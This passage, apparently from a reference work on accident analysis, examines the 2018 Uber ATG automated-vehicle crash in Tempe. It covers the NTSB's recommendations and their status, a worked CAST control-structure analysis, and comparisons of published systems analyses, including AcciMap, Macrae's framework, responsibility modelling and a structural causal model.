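It is less clear whether the rest of an application would have helped. A reviewer would probably have noticed that Uber ATG had no safety plan, and having to write one might have led somebody there to think about distracted drivers. But the company's measures against distraction looked respectable on paper: a phone ban, cameras, spot-checks and the threat of dismissal. It seldom used them, and an application would not have revealed this unless the reviewer asked for records of the checks. The NTSB accepts that nobody has comprehensively studied whether state rules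 of this kind improve safety, and that California and Pennsylvania may not have found the best approach.

### What happened to the recommendations

The NTSB (2019) issued its six recommendations on 11 December 2019 and asked for replies within 90 days. The table gives the latest status the agency has published for each, as of April 2026 for those still open.

| Number | Addressed to | Request | Status |
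|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing an ADS on public roads | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate these reports continually, including how developers monitor their drivers | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators | Open, awaiting response |
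| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have experts evaluate applications before granting a permit | Open, awaiting response |
| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and urge them to do the same as Arizona | Closed 15 December 2020 |
| H-19-52 | Uber ATG | Complete its safety management system | Closed 26 April 2024 |

The NTSB can close a recommendation that nobody has carried out. It has a category for recommendations overtaken by events, for example because a company has gone out of business. Uber sold ATG to Aurora, another developer of automated vehicles, before the SMS was due to be complete. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* mentions the acquisition and gives the date the recommendation was closed, but not the grounds, so it does not show that Uber ATG ever finished its SMS. In May 2019 the system was still "in its infancy",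 and the company expected to need four or five years to complete it.

It is too strong to claim, as the same web page does, that a complete SMS "would have addressed all the issues" that made the tests unsafe. Uber founded ATG in 2015, so on the company's own estimate an SMS begun on the first day would still have been unfinished in March 2018. Individual safeguards take much less time. Within nine months of the crash, Uber ATG had cameras that monitored its drivers' attention and a second person in every car. A company that starts testing on public roads before its SMS is complete can still put the most important safeguards in place first.

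The NTSB's recommendation to the association of motor-vehicle administrators could have only a limited effect, even if the association did everything asked, because it can inform and encourage the states but does not write their rules.

The NTSB's two recommendations to Arizona were still marked "awaiting response" more than six years after its letter. In 2019 the NTSB had criticised the state for changing nothing after the crash. The governor had suspended Uber's tests eight days after Herzberg's death, but other developers could go on testing as Uber had, with one person in the car and without submitting an application. An order in October 2018 set up an institute to do research and recommend policies, but added no requirements for tests. Arizona may have changed its rules later, but the "awaiting response" status suggests that it has not told the NTSB of any change that would answer the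 recommendations.

NHTSA (2020) replied within the 90 days and refused, arguing that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate the safety of an ADS from such reports. Until they did, it considered voluntary disclosure "the best and quickest way" to promote openness and safety. It promised to revisit the recommendations once there was more agreement, and asked the NTSB to classify its reply as an acceptable response.

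NHTSA had a point about the software, since even the NTSB admits that a standard test of how well an ADS recognises what is on the road would be difficult to design. An agency that approved reports it could not judge could also give the public false confidence. But the argument does not cover everything the NTSB asked for. Requiring developers to submit a report does not depend on agreement about how to score it. NHTSA also does not need a measure of software performance to ask how many people are in the car, how often someone reviews the video, and what happens to a driver caught with a phone.

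The disagreement has continued through several years of further testing. While NHTSA was considering a framework for automated driving safety, the NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) cited the Tempe crash and attached a list of recommendations that the agency had not yet acted on. According to the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, updated in April 2026, developers still faced no federal requirements for managing safety risk when testing these vehicles on public roads. Self-assessments remained voluntary, NHTSA still did not evaluate them, and many contained little meaningful information about safety.

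## What does a full control-structure analysis of the crash show?

The failures behind Elaine Herzberg's death range from a rule in Uber's software to an executive order in Arizona. Leveson designed CAST to show how such failures depend on one another, which a list of them would leave out.

The analysis below is a worked illustration based on the NTSB's facts. Neither the NTSB nor Leveson produced it, and another analyst might divide up the controllers differently. The analyst states the loss, the hazard and the safety constraints, draws the control structure, examines each controller, and then looks for problems that involve several controllers. In a graduate course on the method (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2016), the analyst identifies four things for each controller, whether it is a program, a person or an agency: its safety responsibilities, its unsafe decisions and control actions, the flaws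 in its process model, and the context that explains what it did. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* examines the Dutch reactor explosion this way, for a benchmarking exercise led by an EU accident-hazards bureau.

The context matters because investigators already know the outcome. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, lists hindsight bias and a focus on blame among the common traps. An analyst who records only people's mistakes will not learn why others in the same position might repeat them.

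### The loss, the hazard and the constraints

The loss is Herzberg's death. The hazard is that the car fails to keep a safe distance from a road user.

The hazard statement mentions neither the software nor the phone. In its hints for a student assignment, MIT OpenCourseWare advises describing a hazard as a state of the whole system rather than the behaviour of one component. "The software mislabels a pedestrian" would be a poor hazard statement, because a mislabelled pedestrian is in no danger if something else stops the car. It would also place the fault in the software before the analysis had begun.

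Five safety constraints follow from this hazard:

1. The car must be able to stop for, or steer clear of, anyone in its path or about to enter it, however the software classifies them.
2. If the automated driving system (ADS) cannot prevent a collision, another controller must be able to, and must learn of the danger in time.
3. A person who serves as a safeguard must be watching the road, and someone must regularly check this.
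4. Uber ATG must not remove or weaken a safeguard before finding out which other safeguards depend on it.
5. Someone independent of the test programme must confirm that the safeguards work before the cars use public roads.

None of the five constraints held in Tempe. That alone is weak evidence against Uber ATG, because anyone can write constraints after a crash that the crash violated. A fairer test is whether Uber ATG could have written them beforehand. Its rules for drivers show that it had thought about their attention, and its training shows that it had anticipated jaywalkers. The evidence that anyone had considered the constraint on removing safeguards is the weakest.

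### Who controlled what

Three controllers could in principle work the car's brakes: the ADS, the safety driver and Volvo's City Safety. The ADS disengaged as soon as the driver braked, steered or accelerated, so there was a clear rule for conflicts between those two. There was no such rule for conflicts between the ADS and City Safety, which Uber ATG had switched off.

The safety driver got information from the road, audible alerts and a tablet. According to the NTSB, the tablet showed the route and the car's movement during the drive. The NTSB does not mention any display of how the software had classified an object, so she probably had no way to know that the ADS had mistaken a pedestrian for a vehicle.

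The ADS received even less information about the operator. Unlatching the seat belt disengaged the system immediately, which gave it a crude way to check that someone was strapped in. The camera that filmed her belonged to a separate fleet-monitoring device, and nothing in the NTSB's description suggests that its video reached the ADS.

A site manager and 16 supervisors, whom Uber ATG called flight managers, oversaw the drivers in Tempe, with about one supervisor for every 16 drivers. The NTSB's factual report on operations describes a daily briefing on software changes and a debriefing of 10 to 15 minutes after each shift. Supervisors also had the driver-facing video and any notes the drivers had made, or "tagged", on the tablet.

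Uber ATG's management set the braking rules, the staffing and the policies. Management answered to Arizona, which could suspend the tests, and to NHTSA, which could act on safety defects in vehicles. Neither required the company to report regularly on how it supervised its drivers. Volvo, which supplied the car, was outside this hierarchy.

### The controllers one by one

The table has a separate column for missing feedback because process models often go wrong when feedback is missing. An asterisk marks an inference from the NTSB's facts, and "not established" means the published evidence is too thin to support even an inference.

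| Controller | Responsibility | Unsafe control action | Missing feedback | Mistaken process model | Why it made sense at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | Drive the route without hitting anyone | Did not slow for Herzberg; withheld braking for one second, then planned only a gradual slowdown | Whether the safety driver was watching | Herzberg would stay still or follow a lane; the driver would handle an emergency | Its designers wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms |
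| Safety driver | Watch the road and the ADS; take over to prevent a collision | Looked down for about five seconds; did not brake before impact | Any signal that the ADS was withholding braking | The car could manage without her for a few seconds* | She had supervised the ADS for 152 hours, and it seldom failed* |
| Supervisors | See that drivers follow the rules | Rarely reviewed driver-facing video | Routine figures on where drivers looked | A driver whom nobody had reported was obeying the phone ban* | Not established |
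| Uber ATG management | Give an unfinished ADS enough safeguards, and check them | Put one person in each car, with City Safety off and the ADS's emergency braking restricted | How often drivers looked away | An attentive driver would catch what the software missed | The new tablet simplified note-taking, and the company could run more cars |
| Volvo | Supply a car that is safe with the buyer's equipment added | Enabled Uber ATG to switch off City Safety without an equal substitute | Not established | Not established | The two systems' radars and brake commands could conflict |
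| Arizona | Protect the public during tests | Allowed tests without reviewing the developer's safeguards | Any account of how Uber ATG kept its drivers attentive | A person in the car was a sufficient safeguard* | The governor had told state agencies to support testing |
| NHTSA | Set and enforce vehicle safety standards | Left safety reports voluntary and did not evaluate them | A safety report from Uber ATG before the crash | Developers would disclose enough without an obligation* | Nobody had an agreed way to measure the safety of an ADS |

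Some entries in the table are less certain than they look. The safety driver's process model is inferred from her behaviour, because the account she gave investigators conflicts with the video and she never testified at a trial after pleading guilty. Her behaviour is consistent with believing that the car could cope, but equally consistent with not having thought about it.

The blank for the supervisors matters more for prevention, because each possible explanation calls for a different remedy. The NTSB records that supervisors rarely watched the video, but not why. Sixteen drivers on shifts of at least eight and a half hours produce more than 130 hours of video, so no supervisor could have watched it all, but the volume does not explain why they watched hardly any. Perhaps they lacked the time, nobody told them to check a set amount, or they thought the phone ban was working.

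An analysis of Volvo's role would need to establish whether its engineers knew that the ADS would not brake hard for a crash it could not avoid. If they did not know, Volvo lacked feedback from its customer, and if they did, it accepted a risk it could have refused.

NHTSA explained its position in its 2020 reply to the NTSB, but that reply may not reflect what it thought in 2018. There is some earlier evidence. According to the NTSB, NHTSA's first policy on automated vehicles, in 2016, mentioned that the reports might become mandatory. The voluntary scheme may have looked like a first step at the time.

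The entry for the ADS needs to distinguish false values from missing ones. The software held a false value when it predicted that Herzberg would stay in the next lane. The designers expected the driver to act, but the program apparently had no variable for whether she was looking. Better road-facing sensors would have helped with the false prediction but could not have given the ADS any information about the driver.

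### Two controllers waiting for each other

When the ADS detected an emergency, it withheld braking for a second to check the hazard and give the driver time to act. The driver was relying on the ADS to drive because it seldom failed. Each controller left the braking to the other, and neither had the information to tell that the other was not braking.

Uber ATG already had a way to alert the driver, and used it for problems less urgent than a collision. If the car was about to leave its mapped area, the ADS sounded an early alert, then a second one if the driver had not taken over, and began to slow down. If a sensor failed or the system had trouble recording data, the ADS disengaged and sounded an alert immediately. An imminent collision did not trigger an immediate alert. A driver used to this arrangement might reasonably have taken silence to mean that the ADS had things under control.

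Uber ATG's instructions did not make the division of work much clearer. The NTSB's factual report says drivers were to take over if the car left its route or made any unsafe manoeuvre, such as encroaching on another lane or running a red light. The final report describes a narrower role in emergencies, with the driver intervening only when a collision was truly imminent. The two accounts are compatible, because the car has not yet made an unsafe manoeuvre just because a pedestrian is in the next lane. But the driver must still decide how long to trust a car that is approaching someone and has not begun to slow.

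The ADS declared an emergency too late for even an attentive driver to stop the car if she began to react only then. The operator could have prevented the crash only by noticing Herzberg earlier, on her own, which makes the reliance on her look worse.

An alert at the start of the pause would therefore have been only a small improvement. Uber ATG could have designed an earlier alert that responded to uncertainty, because the software had begun switching Herzberg's label back and forth 3.8 seconds before impact. But if labels often switched like this on ordinary trips, the alert would have sounded so often that drivers would have learned to ignore it. The NTSB gives no figure for how often labels switched.

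Giving the ADS information about the driver looks more promising than the reverse. If the ADS had detected that the driver was looking down, it could have slowed the car or sounded a warning well before the emergency, without needing any information about Herzberg.

The missing signal is the clearest case in Tempe of what Leveson, in *STPA Handbook*, calls an unsafe interaction. No part of the car broke when the pause began without a signal, so an investigator looking for broken parts would have found nothing to repair.

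### What management could see

According to the NTSB, Uber ATG regularly reviewed video from the ADS's eleven cameras to help develop the software, but it rarely reviewed video of the drivers. This suggests that the company could organise routine video review when it considered the results useful.

Much of its other information about the software came from the drivers. They used the tablet to note unusual events outside, odd behaviour by the ADS and problems with the equipment. After a driver took over, two icons appeared for ten seconds, and she pressed "Critical" if the situation had been potentially hazardous or "Autonomy" if it had not. Drivers could also report problems in the debriefing after each shift.

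All of these depended on the driver seeing what happened. If the ADS passed too close to a pedestrian while the driver was looking at a phone, the driver would not take over, tag the event or mention it at the debriefing. The number of critical takeovers could therefore fall because the software had improved or because drivers had stopped watching, and managers could not tell which from the number alone. The valve indicator at Three Mile Island was misleading in much the same way.

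Engineers could also replay the ADS's data to look for dangerous moments that nobody had tagged. This would have been a partial remedy, but the NTSB does not say how often they did it. Software that misjudged a pedestrian's path might also have failed to mark the episode as dangerous.

Management relied on the driver to catch the ADS's errors and, largely, to report them, so a single lapse of attention could defeat both safeguards. Uber ATG had both the tags and driver-facing video, and combining the tags with a modest sample of the video would have helped distinguish better software from worse monitoring.

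Another part of the job may have discouraged vigilance slightly. According to the NTSB's factual report, drivers' duties included operating the cars "to demonstrate the safety and reliability" of the technology and acting as its ambassadors to the public. This may be just the language of a job advertisement. Still, demonstrating that a system is reliable is a different task from looking for signs that it is not, and the driver was responsible for both.

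### How reasonable decisions removed the backups

Several of the decisions in the main table had respectable reasons. Setting them beside the safeguards they removed shows how they affected one another.

| Decision | Main reason | Backup that it removed or weakened | What then had to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold braking for one second, and do not brake hard if the crash is unavoidable | Avoid dangerous manoeuvres after false alarms | Emergency braking by the ADS | The driver, or City Safety |
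| Switch off City Safety during automated driving | Avoid radar interference and conflicting brake commands | Independent warning and braking | The ADS, or the driver |
| Replace the second operator with a tablet | Simpler note-taking, and more cars in use | A second person watching the road and reminding the driver to do so | The driver alone |
| Check driver-facing video mostly after reports | Not established | Regular detection of inattentive drivers | Colleagues who saw and reported violations |

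The right-hand column lists many safeguards that a decision in another row removes. Withholding braking is less risky if City Safety can still act, and switching off City Safety is less risky if the ADS brakes hard. Checking video only after a report is more sensible when each driver has a colleague in the next seat. With all four decisions in place, every safeguard except the driver depended on another that was missing or weakened. That left only her attention, which nobody was checking regularly.

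A calculation with invented numbers shows how the growing risk could have gone unnoticed. Suppose four safeguards could each prevent a crash after the software mispredicts someone's path: hard braking by the ADS, City Safety, a second operator and the safety driver. If each fails in one emergency in ten, independently of the others, all four fail together in one emergency in 10,000. Removing one safeguard raises the rate to one in 1,000, which may still seem tolerable to the team proposing the change. Removing three raises it to one in ten, a thousand times the original rate.

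Real safeguards are not independent, which makes the result worse here. A second operator also helps keep the driver attentive, so removing that person weakens the remaining safeguard. If the driver is looking down a third of the time, as Vasquez was, the final figure is closer to one in three than one in ten.

The NTSB had already recognised this interaction. It wrote that the effect of removing one layer of safety depends on the "existence and capability" of the others, and it considered the loss of the second operator more serious because technical decisions had weakened other layers. A control analysis adds the question of who at Uber ATG was responsible for comparing a braking rule with a staffing plan.

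Quite possibly nobody at Uber ATG considered how many people would be in the car. The company had a technical System Safety team, but the published evidence does not show whether that team did. Some of the changes after the crash point to a gap. Uber ATG formed a new core team, partly to improve the link between development and testing. Its internal review also recommended a formal process for approving and testing changes to the tablet's design before they reached the whole fleet, which suggests that the company had no working process of this kind.

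Knowing when each decision was made would help to show where a review should have caught the problem, but the NTSB does not date the decisions on the pause or City Safety. If the engineers chose the pause while every car carried two people, the operations department later halved the crew they had designed it for, and the staffing change needed closer review. If they chose it after the crew was cut, they knew that one person would have to deal with every emergency, and the pause itself needed closer review.

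Uber ATG carried passengers on some of its test drives until November 2017, when it stopped to concentrate on development. It had removed the second operator in September and October, so within about three months the drivers lost everyone who had regularly or occasionally ridden with them. Ending the passenger rides was probably good for safety overall, since it put fewer people at risk, but it also removed people who could see a driver looking at a phone and complain about it.

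Some of these decisions were sounder than others. The concern about false alarms does not fully justify the gradual slowdown after the pause, and there may have been no good reason to leave the video unwatched. The column headed "why it made sense at the time" is better read as a list of reasons that will probably occur to the next developer too than as an excuse for everybody involved.

### Four recommendations, and how the NTSB's compare

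These recommendations follow from the gaps in the tables:

1. Developers should give an ADS continuous information about whether its safety driver is watching the road. The ADS should warn her when she looks away, slow the car if she does not respond, and alert her as soon as it detects an emergency.
2. Before anyone removes or weakens a safeguard, a person outside the team proposing the change should identify the other safeguards that depend on it. Suppliers should see the result before they help to switch off their own systems.
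3. Supervisors should review a random sample of driver-facing video, record every check, and report the results to someone who does not run the tests.
4. Regulators should require records that show safeguards in use, as well as a plan that describes them.

After the 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB asked six makers of cars with driver-assistance systems to find better ways to detect and alert disengaged drivers. After Tempe, it asked NHTSA to judge whether developers' plans included adequate driver monitoring. Neither request would make the car change how it drives when the monitor detects a disengaged driver. The camera that Uber ATG installed after the crash warns the driver and her supervisor, but the NTSB does not describe it as slowing the car.

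If the driver looked away, it would be safer for such a system to slow the car than to disengage the ADS, which would hand control to someone who was not looking at the road. The delay before the warning also matters. Vasquez's last look down began about six seconds before impact. A chime after three seconds would have left her about 1.7 seconds to look up, recognise the danger and brake fully in time to stop, which is tight but possible. A chime after five seconds would have sounded at about the moment she looked up anyway. With either delay, the system would also have detected her 26.5-second look on the first lap, more than 23 minutes before the crash, when a supervisor still had time to call her in.

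The recommendation on reviewing changes is the closest to the NTSB's request that Uber ATG complete its safety management system. Such a system includes deciding when to modify existing safeguards, so a complete one should cover this kind of review. Uber ATG could have started on this part at its next design meeting. The NTSB made no recommendation to Volvo, and there was little need for one because Volvo and Uber ATG had already made their systems compatible, though other suppliers may receive similar requests.

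Random checks of video would have taken little work. If one shift in 20 included an obvious violation, a random sample of 60 shifts would have had about a 95 percent chance of including at least one such shift. That is fewer than four shifts for each of the 16 supervisors in Tempe. Reviewers would have to watch enough of each shift to see the violation, but fairly short samples should reveal prolonged phone use. Consultants that Uber ATG hired after the crash recommended periodic, unannounced checks of its drivers. The NTSB reported this advice, but its own recommendation refers only to "safety assurance" in general.

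The difference on regulation is smaller, since the NTSB also wanted regulators to examine how developers would deal with inattentive drivers. But it asked for plans, and Uber ATG's measures looked good on paper. Requesting records of their use would have revealed how seldom the company applied them. A company can falsify records or submit only some of them, so a regulator would also need the power to inspect the originals.

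The NTSB's recommendations mostly concern the upper part of the control structure, and only one of the six went to a developer. This made sense for Uber ATG, which had already changed much of what it did. The NTSB did not directly ask other developers to do the same. It relied on regulators to reach them, and NHTSA declined to do so.

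## What have published systems analyses of the crash found?

CAST is one of many accident-analysis methods, and researchers have applied at least eleven of them to the Tempe crash. The main studies, published between 2019 and 2024, largely agree about what went wrong, from the safety driver's inattention to the weak regulation. But they drew on overlapping sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of methods suggests. Their differences are more informative. Some come from the method, and others from how much the NTSB had published at the time.

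### Eight methods applied to one crash

*Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, *Safety Science*, 2019) compared eight methods by applying each to the Tempe crash. The aim was to find a method that a national road-collision investigation body could use. Britain had no such body in 2019, although about 1,700 people a year died on its roads and it had national bodies to investigate air, sea and rail accidents. The article is based on an RAC Foundation report of the same title, published in March 2019. The NTSB's final report was still eight months away, so the researchers relied on its short preliminary report and on news stories.

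The last column of the table gives their judgement of how many of six levels, from equipment up to government, each method normally covers.

| Method | How it works | What the Tempe analysis contained | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | Links decisions and events across levels | 19 actors and 39 decisions, actions and events | 6 |
| STAMP-CAST | Looks for inadequate control and feedback | Control flaws at every level, including Volvo's letting Uber switch off City Safety | 6 |
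| EAST | Maps networks of tasks, information and people | Poor performance in 9 of 16 tasks, 8 of 26 pieces of information and 5 of 19 social nodes | 5 |
| FRAM | Looks for ordinary variations that combine dangerously | Unsafe behaviour in 7 of 13 functions | 4 |
| HFACS | Sorts failures into fixed categories | 12 failures, from poor supervision to drug use | 4 |
| Fault tree | Traces one event back through its joint or alternative causes | Three joint causes: the crossing place, the disabled braking and the driver's late response | 4 |
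| STEP | Plots each actor's actions on a timeline | Events from the car's departure to the emergency call | 4 |
| Bow-tie | Sets out the threats to a system, its defences and the consequences | Six threats, with no working defence against any of them | 3 |

AcciMap, Rasmussen's technique, starts with a list of everyone who shares responsibility for safety, arranged by level. The analyst then identifies what each actor did, or failed to do, that influenced the accident, and draws arrows showing how one decision affected another. For the Tempe crash, Stanton and colleagues added two levels at the top for national committees and international influences. They placed the lack of standards for automated driving at these levels, because it left Uber without technical guidance on interfaces, safety or testing.

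They drew 21 recommendations from the map. Some resemble the NTSB's, such as requiring permits for tests, but others cover matters that the NTSB's recommendations did not. They wanted planners to fence off medians that people might mistake for crossings. They also wanted two people in each test car, taking turns to watch the road and each with a set of controls. Dual controls would fix a weakness of Uber's old two-person crews, in which the second operator had no brake pedal.

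FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, is based on the idea that people and machines never perform a task in exactly the same way twice. This variation is normal and often necessary, but several ordinary variations can combine to cause an accident. The analyst describes what the system does as a set of linked functions and looks for ways that variation in one could affect another. The Tempe analysis made little use of this idea. It mostly identified functions that had gone wrong, such as reading the sign, classifying the pedestrian and watching the road. A fuller study would also have examined how the same functions varied on the roughly 50,000 laps that Uber's cars had driven before the crash.

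Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap. It did best on their practical criteria, such as ease of use, and covered six of Rasmussen's seven principles of how accidents happen, while no other method covered more than five. But Rasmussen devised AcciMap from the same theory, as they acknowledge, which gave it an advantage. They also scored the practical criteria themselves, although it counts in their favour that they ranked AcciMap above EAST, which they tested in a version Stanton co-developed. The comparison is good evidence that AcciMap suits Rasmussen's view of accidents, but it does not show that it finds the true causes more often than the other methods.

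### How the early record shaped the results

All eight analyses include the disabled emergency braking, where Herzberg crossed, and the driver's failure to watch the road. One team produced all of them from the same sources, so their agreement is unsurprising, and they also share that team's mistakes.

The researchers' most serious mistake was to confuse Uber's braking rule with Volvo's AEB. They wrote that Uber's software identified the pedestrian and activated the AEB, which did not respond because engineers had disabled it. In fact, the ADS did its own braking and did not rely on Volvo's system. Their advice to leave a car's built-in safety systems on was sound, but following it would not have removed the one-second pause, which the NTSB had not yet described. They also thought the road was unlit and recommended better lighting, but according to the final report, streetlights lit the road.

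Their CAST analysis shows how much such gaps matter. They concluded that the failures had "to do mainly with control rather than feedback", but the CAST analysis in the previous section found missing feedback for six of the seven controllers. That finding depended on the NTSB's final report, which an investigator using CAST in early 2019 would not have had.

The choice of method also affected the findings, even when the sources were the same. Using EAST, the researchers noticed that the car did not monitor the driver's alertness. Their account of the CAST analysis does not mention this. The fault tree, as they describe it, has no branch for the software's wrong labels. Someone who read only the fault tree would see a pedestrian in the wrong place, a disabled brake and a distracted driver, and would have no reason to ask why the software had recognised the danger so late.

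### Evidence from outside the NTSB's report

Carl Macrae, of Nottingham University Business School, drew on far more material. In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022), he analysed 48 documents: 18 from the NTSB's investigation, seven that Uber had published or commissioned, and 23 press reports. He labelled every factor that seemed relevant and grouped the labels into broader concepts, returning to the documents until the concepts accounted for all the main failures. His framework has five sources of risk and 24 patterns. The table gives one pattern from each source of risk.

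| Source of risk | Where the risk arises | Example from Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | In how parts of the system affect one another | "Failure cascades": wrong labels led to wrong predictions, and then to late braking |
| Organisational | In supervision, expertise and working arrangements | "Supervisory degradation": one operator per car, whose attention nobody routinely checked |
| Technological | In what the technology can and cannot do | "Hazard masking": a change of label hid the pedestrian's earlier movement |
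| Epistemic | In what people do not know about the system | "Learning lag": the tests reportedly produced more surprises than staff could review |
| Cultural | In shared values, beliefs and habits | "Performative production": the company pursued miles driven, a poor measure of progress |

The 24 patterns overlap heavily. The one-second pause, for example, appears under structural, organisational and technological risk. The patterns are therefore better read as ways of looking at the crash than as separate causes, and Macrae calls the framework provisional.

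The press reports add evidence that the NTSB did not use, most importantly about Uber's braking rule. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the pause because of false alarms. According to the reports Macrae cites, Uber ATG issued new "rider-experience metrics" in November 2017 that allowed no more than one bad experience per ride. A few days later, it stopped the ADS from braking in emergencies and also disabled emergency swerving, though it soon restored the swerving. Uber's new chief executive was reportedly considering closing the division, whose leaders wanted to impress him on a test drive.

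Concerns about comfort and false alarms could both have motivated the rule, since unnecessary braking makes a ride unpleasant. Uber reportedly also defended the change on safety grounds, because sudden manoeuvres could surprise other road users. False alarms poorly explain why the system did not brake hard even after a full second of checking. A concern for comfort would help explain it, because hard braking is uncomfortable even when the hazard is real.

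If the press reports have the order right, Uber ATG restricted emergency braking after removing the second operator that autumn, so whoever approved the restriction could have known that the driver would have no help. Uber ATG also stopped carrying passengers that November. The new metrics would therefore have served any current customers less than the chief executive's ride and the planned taxi service, which was reportedly due by the end of 2018.

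Macrae considers the press reports well sourced, with many based on accounts from several people in the company, though he accepts that some of the reporting is contested. A few of the figures are hard to reconcile with the official record. According to one report, a test car was damaged almost every other day in the month before the crash. The NTSB's count for cars that the ADS was driving averages roughly two crashes or incidents a month. The press figure may include minor damage and cars that people were driving.

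Another report said the fleet had one disengagement every one to three miles in the three weeks before the crash. That rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that the safety driver stopped watching because the ADS seldom failed. However, the count may include routine, harmless disengagements, and on the night of the crash the ADS had driven for about 19 minutes without one. The press figure makes it less certain how reliable the system seemed to its operators, but it does not refute the NTSB's account of complacency.

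The reports also suggest that Uber ATG had too little feedback about its cars as well as its drivers. After one test car drove on the pavement, it reportedly took several days and a manager's persistence to get the event reviewed. The manager warned that the fleet had grown too large for the staff who reviewed its behaviour. Uber confirmed at least part of this account in its safety report, which acknowledged that counting autonomous miles could create "perverse incentives".

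Macrae also cites a police calculation that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet (0.64 metres) to get clear of the car. By the earlier arithmetic, immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have let her walk another 0.8 metres, so the car might just have missed her. Macrae attributes to the NTSB the view that Volvo's AEB "would likely have prevented" a fatal collision, but the agency wrote only that a standard XC90 "might" have done so.

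### Who was responsible, and in what sense?

Ryan and colleagues, most of them computer scientists at the University of York, asked who had which task and who had to answer for it. In Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, the basic statement takes the form "Actor A is responsible for occurrence O", where the occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. The statement can have four meanings:

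- **Role responsibility:** the task or duty belongs to the actor's job.
- **Causal responsibility:** the actor helped to bring the occurrence about.
- **Legal responsibility:** the actor may have to pay compensation or face punishment.
- **Moral responsibility:** the actor may deserve praise or blame.

The analyst first draws a diagram of the actors, their tasks and the things they rely on, such as warnings. The analyst then uses a list of prompts to check whether each task was missing, late, insufficient, misassigned, or one task too many for the person doing it. In the Tempe diagram, "warning of collision" becomes "late warning of collision", and the link from the ADS to the warning changes from a role to a cause. The method builds on *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* (Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli, 2023), which examined each actor and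 kind of responsibility separately.

The clearest gap is between contributing to the crash and being held legally liable for it. Ryan and colleagues judge that four failings by Uber ATG contributed to the crash: limited monitoring of the driver, poor risk analysis, the deactivated AEB and the lack of a safety culture. They identify no specific legal duty for any of the four, and they mark Uber's liability as "not tested" because no court ruled on it. The safety driver is the only actor in their table with any established liability, which came through her guilty plea. The ADS also contributed to the crash, but software cannot be a defendant and they do not consider it a moral agent.

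They also trace how risk moved towards the driver. Poor risk analysis led to weaknesses in the ADS, which then warned her too late, removing a safeguard that should have made her job easier. Lawyers and engineers call an operator in this position a "liability sink", a concept similar to Elish's moral crumple zone. The diagram adds to Elish's idea by showing whose unfinished tasks increased the operator's burden. An employer could in principle check for such tasks before an accident.

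One of Ryan and colleagues' moral judgements is unconvincing. They hold Uber ATG morally responsible for its poor safety culture but only causally responsible for its poor risk analysis, because the poor analysis may not have been voluntary given the pressure to deliver. That pressure could excuse an engineer who feared for her job, but it is a weak excuse for the company, whose managers set the targets and could have changed them. Ryan and colleagues treat Uber ATG as a single actor because public documents do not name the individuals, so their analysis does not distinguish those who applied the pressure from those who were under it.

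The study is also less independent than its different method suggests, because it takes its claim about pressure from Macrae, who took it from the press. Ryan and colleagues state that the ADS used machine learning both to classify objects and to predict their paths, but the NTSB's published evidence does not establish this.

### Testing causes with equations

*Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) presents a structural causal model of the crash. Such a model consists of variables and equations that determine some variables from others. To test whether a variable was a cause, the analyst changes its value, recalculates everything that depends on it and sees whether the outcome changes.

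In this model, every variable is either true or false. *U*, *V* and *D* stand for what Uber, Volvo and the driver do. *U* is true if Uber influences the software or the emergency braking, *V* is true if Volvo's emergency braking is enabled, and *D* is true if the driver tries to avoid the collision. Four equations determine the rest:

- *S* = *U*. Uber's software acts if Uber has made it do so.
- *E* = *V* if *U* is false; otherwise *E* is false. Volvo's braking acts if it is enabled, unless Uber blocks it.
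- *T* = *S* or *E* or *D*. The car avoids the pedestrian if any of the three acts.
- *P* = not *T*. Otherwise, a collision occurs.

Kacianka starts with *U*, *V* and *D* all false. *S* and *E* are then false, so *T* is false and *P* is true, meaning the car hits the pedestrian. If *U* is true instead, *S* becomes true, so *T* is true and *P* is false. Because Uber could have prevented the collision, Uber is a cause of it. Changing *D* instead has the same effect, so the driver is a cause too. In a car whose driver has no controls, the third equation becomes *T* = *S* or *E*. Changing *D* then makes no difference, so the driver can be neither a cause of the collision nor accountable for it.

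The model cannot represent what happened in Tempe. Uber had blocked Volvo's braking, which requires *U* to be true, but Uber's software did not avoid the pedestrian, which requires *U* to be false. Splitting *U* into two variables fixes this, with one for whether Uber's software acts and another for whether Uber switches off Volvo's system. The table shows the revised model, which is this reference's own revision, not Kacianka's.

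| Change to what happened | Uber's software acts | Volvo's AEB acts | Driver acts | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No | Yes |
| The software acts in time | Yes | No | No | No |
| Uber leaves Volvo's AEB on | No | Yes | No | No |
| The driver acts in time | No | No | Yes | No |
| Volvo does not enable its AEB | No | No | No | Yes |

In the model, any one of three changes would have prevented the collision, and the equations don't rank them. This supports the earlier objection to the NTSB's decision to put the driver first. But the model simplifies a great deal. It assumes that Volvo's AEB would certainly have avoided hitting Herzberg, when it might only have reduced the impact speed, and it leaves out supervisors and regulators.

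The last row seems to clear Volvo, as Kacianka also concludes, because whether Volvo enabled its AEB made no difference once Uber had switched the system off. This result depends on which of Volvo's decisions the analyst includes in the model. If the model also had a variable for whether Volvo let Uber switch the system off, changing that variable would have kept the AEB on and prevented the collision, so Volvo would become a cause. Stanton and colleagues included this permission in their CAST analysis.

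In the model, accountability is clearest when the driver has no control, because only Uber is left to answer for a collision. Kacianka points out that a manufacturer may still prefer to keep a human in the loop, since the machine can then make wrong decisions without the manufacturer being clearly accountable.

### Would other analysts find the same things?

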